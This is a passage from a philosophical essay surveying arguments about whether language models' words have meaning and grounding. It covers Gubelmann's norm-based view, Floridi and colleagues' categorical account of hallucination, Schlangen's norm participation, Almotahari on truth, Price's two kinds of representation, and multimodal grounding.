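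Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, takes a more favorable view of base models. He identifies five existing positions and argues for a sixth. On his view, a base model's words, like a chatbot's, play a role in inference and refer to things, and their reference has both internal and external causes.

### Do norms remove the problem?

Gubelmann thinks that Harnad's symbol grounding problem doesn't apply to language models. In his view, the problem arose from a theory that the mind works by manipulating inner symbols. Nobody uses these symbols according to public norms, so it is unclear how they could mean anything. English speakers, however, follow norms when they use English. "This is a dog" has a meaning and "tkr br drkg" doesn't, because English speakers have a norm for using the first to make a claim and no such norm for the second. These norms leave patterns in text,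 and a model may infer the norms from those patterns and so learn the meanings.

Gubelmann rejects the vector version of the problem because he sees no reason to regard vectors as inner symbols. Part of his case is that models were poor at systematic reasoning, such as drawing valid deductions. That evidence is now out of date, since models have produced long proofs that a computer checked step by step. Gubelmann said he would have to reconsider his argument if researchers found good reasons to attribute an inner language to models. Skill at deduction might be such a reason, though a system might also reason well without an inner language.

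The larger difficulty is that norms for using words also govern what people say when they look at things. A model can infer from text that people should say "crack" when they see one, but that doesn't mean it can follow the norm. Someone can read that a waiter should call a certain smell "corked" and still be unable to identify a corked wine.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that models get round the grounding problem without solving it, by exploiting text that people have already grounded. They use category theory to compare two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. In the first, the person consults reliable sources and interprets them. In the second, she prompts a model and interprets its output. For a situation h in which someone has a question, the model's route is sound if

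P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

P_AI(h) contains the claims that a person would find in the model's answer, and P_human(h) contains those that a suitably idealised person could draw from reliable sources. The answer is a hallucination if it fails the condition P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), which requires every claim in the first set to be in the second. Suppose the county's records show that a bridge is open to cars but closed to lorries. If the model answers that the bridge is open to both, its claim about lorries is not in P_human(h), so the answer is a hallucination. Because the definition depends on whether reliable sources support a claim, a guess that happens to be true can also be a hallucination.

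The formal account also includes an arrow for experience, which runs directly from people to the world, but it has no such arrow for models. Floridi and his co-authors argue that a model therefore learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. In their view, the model has inherited the results of human grounding without acquiring the capacity for it.

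The diagram can't prove this, because Floridi and colleagues drew it on the assumption that models have no experience arrow. Their example about Paris also fits many people. Someone who has never been to Mongolia may know its capital only because others have written or said it, but we don't conclude that she knows only what people say. Floridi and colleagues could reply that she has visited other cities and can connect the word "capital" with what she saw there. That is reasonable, but it means the problem is the model's lack of perception rather than learning from other people's words in itself.

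Floridi and colleagues argue against Gubelmann that training on human feedback does not make a model take part in normative practices, because a reward changes the model's weights but the model does not treat it as a reason it could accept or reject. They may be right, but Gubelmann's main argument concerns patterns a model could learn in pre-training. The two views are partly compatible, since a model could learn from text the norms for using a word and still depend entirely on people for the word's connection to the world.

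### Taking part in norms

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, agrees that norms ground language, but he thinks that conforming to them isn't enough. Speakers must also be able to offer norms as reasons, ask for them and dispute them. His example is an image-captioning system that writes "there is a tiger" when shown a tiger. If someone objected that the animal was a leopard, a human speaker could point out that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, but the captioning system has no way to respond.

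People also dispute the norms themselves. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists classify them as fruit. According to Schlangen, people learn to take part in norms early. He cites a 1986 study in which about half of infants' early attempts to communicate led to some kind of repair.

On Schlangen's account, speakers must get the connections between the world, language and action right, and must also treat those connections as norms. In 2022 he thought that language systems only conformed to norms. Current assistants can argue about whether tigers have stripes or spots, so part of that contrast no longer holds. But he doesn't suggest that arguing about tigers can replace seeing them. He also requires speakers to bear the consequences of what they say, which raises the question of answerability again.

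In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that models don't understand truth. He starts from Michael Dummett's comparison of truth with winning at chess. Someone who can sort final positions into wins and losses, but doesn't know that players try to win, doesn't fully grasp the concept of winning. Similarly, to understand what it means for an English sentence to be true, a speaker has to know how to use truth to guide her assertions. For Almotahari, this means being disposed to get things right for the listener, which requires a kind of respect.

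He argues that anyone who shows us this respect is owed respect in return, and that we don't owe it to present models. He concludes that these models can't have such respect and don't understand truth. But then it is hard to see how they could know what a declarative sentence means. This is a problem for inferentialists too, since they usually hold that someone who grasps a sentence's inferential role can also grasp what would make it true.

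Almotahari's argument is weak where it infers that models don't understand truth because they don't respect it. A con man may not care about getting things right for his victims, but he understands truth very well, which is why his lies work. Almotahari allows that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it, like a violinist with an injured hand. He thinks models are different because they would need something added, whereas the violinist only needs an obstacle removed. But the con man may also need something added, namely concern for other people. If he can understand truth without it, a model's lack of respect for truth doesn't show that it fails to understand truth.

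### Price's two kinds of representation

Leighton uses the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between i-representations and e-representations to separate inference from grounding. Something is an i-representation because of its role in inference. "The cat is on the mat" is one, since it implies that something is on the mat and conflicts with "the cat is outside". An e-representation tracks something in the environment, as the needle on a fuel gauge tracks the petrol in the tank.

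Leighton then distinguishes two ways of tracking. The gauge works even if nobody reads it, because petrol moves the needle. But people have to revise a map of Pittsburgh when the city builds a street, and sentences are more like the map. On Leighton's minimal account, a sentence is about the world when people are entitled to treat it that way. To be entitled to do so, they need a practice in which they can challenge the sentence, must withdraw it if it proves wrong, and accept observations as evidence against it.

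By this standard, the assistant's sentence can be about the bridge, because the engineer can inspect the girder and reject what the assistant wrote. Other philosophers would require more, such as an intention or a causal link. Leighton leaves that dispute open but credits models with i-representation either way.

His distinction also clarifies what a base model does when it continues the conversation at the bridge. If a researcher invented the conversation, there is no bridge to inspect, so "the bridge is safe" describes nothing real. The same would be true if a novelist had written it. This doesn't show that "crack" is meaningless in the text. A test on an invented conversation can show that a model handles the inferences well, but not that it can refer to a particular bridge.

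### Images, tools and robot bodies

Many current models accept images, and software can connect them to search engines, databases and machines. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that models have changed in these ways since they first wrote about vector grounding. Searle considered a similar change in 1980, when critics suggested putting his Chinese room inside a robot with sensors. He replied that the man in the room would receive the sensor signals as more symbols he didn't understand.

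Recent experiments suggest that models can use information from images to choose words. Floridi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who trained models on data that separated descriptions or images of a scene from the words used to talk about it. A matching scene made the corresponding word more probable than its usual associations with other words would predict. The researchers also found parts of the models' middle layers that carried information from the scene to the point of prediction, and when they disabled some of these parts, the models predicted the words less well. The models therefore used the link between scene and word, but in the text-only version the scene was a description, so the link was between two pieces of text.

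The resulting understanding can still differ from a person's. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) found that models trained on images and text responded to some visual features but differed from people in their sensitivity to affordances, the actions an object makes possible. Carta and colleagues (2023) trained language models by letting them act in interactive environments and learn from the results. This better matched the models' language to their actions, though only in limited domains.

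Floridi and colleagues think that neither images nor tools give a model grounding of its own. They classify photographs as representations made by people, and treat the results of a tool as more content for the model to process. This works well for a web search, which returns more writing. It is less convincing for a strain gauge fixed to a girder, because the gauge's readings change when the girder bends and nobody writes them. If a model reads the gauge and can lower a barrier, its language is connected to the world through both measurement and action, at least for that girder.

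Floridi and colleagues could reply that the model still receives only digital signals, but a human brain receives only nerve signals, and we don't conclude that people have no contact with the world. They also emphasise the richness of human experience. If grounding requires conscious experience, better sensors would not necessarily supply it, and the question would be whether the system feels anything rather than whether its words connect to the world.

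Even if a camera or gauge grounds a model's words, pre-training on text may have contributed to that grounding. Researchers could test this by training a text-only base model with a camera to recognise only cracks and rust. They would then show it a dent, without ever having paired the word "dent" with an image. If the model named the dent correctly, and a similar model without text pre-training couldn't, the first model must have used what it had learned about dents from text. If it could name only cracks and rust, it would have learned from text how to reason about faults but not how to recognise them.

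Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a related task in which a text-only model matches colour words such as "cyan" to the numerical codes computers use for them. A correct answer may show that the model has learned from text how colours are related. But web pages often list colour names beside their codes, so the model may have memorised the pair. A better test would give the model a few examples of a new numerical code and see whether it could work out the codes for other colours.

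### Where competence and grounding come apart

Schlangen gives an example from 2022 of a text-only model, GPT-3, that could talk about colours but not see them. Asked to describe green and red, it associated green with nature and red with passion. When he imagined holding two objects up to the screen and asked which was green, it repeated its description of green. As he says, the test is unfair because the model had no camera. But it shows how someone could know a lot of what people say about green without being able to pick out anything green.

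"Phlogiston" is a different case, because the people who used the word could see. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. They made claims about it, argued over them and did experiments, but there was no such substance. Piwek uses the example to argue against making meaning depend on truth conditions, since what the chemists said still had meaning. They used the word competently, so a word can have a role in reasoning even if it refers to nothing.

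A simple crack detector has grounding without linguistic competence. Suppose a camera on the bridge triggers an alarm and lowers a barrier whenever it detects a crack in the girder. The detector has causal contact with cracks, a form of perception and action, and a function, since engineers tuned it to find cracks. Yet it can't infer that the crack undermines the claim that the bridge is safe, or that the March inspection is no longer enough to support that claim. A text-only base model might make both inferences without ever having detected a crack. If the engineer fed the detector's alarms into the model as text, the model could withdraw the claim "the bridge is safe" because of a real crack in the girder, though only the detector would have responded to the crack directly.
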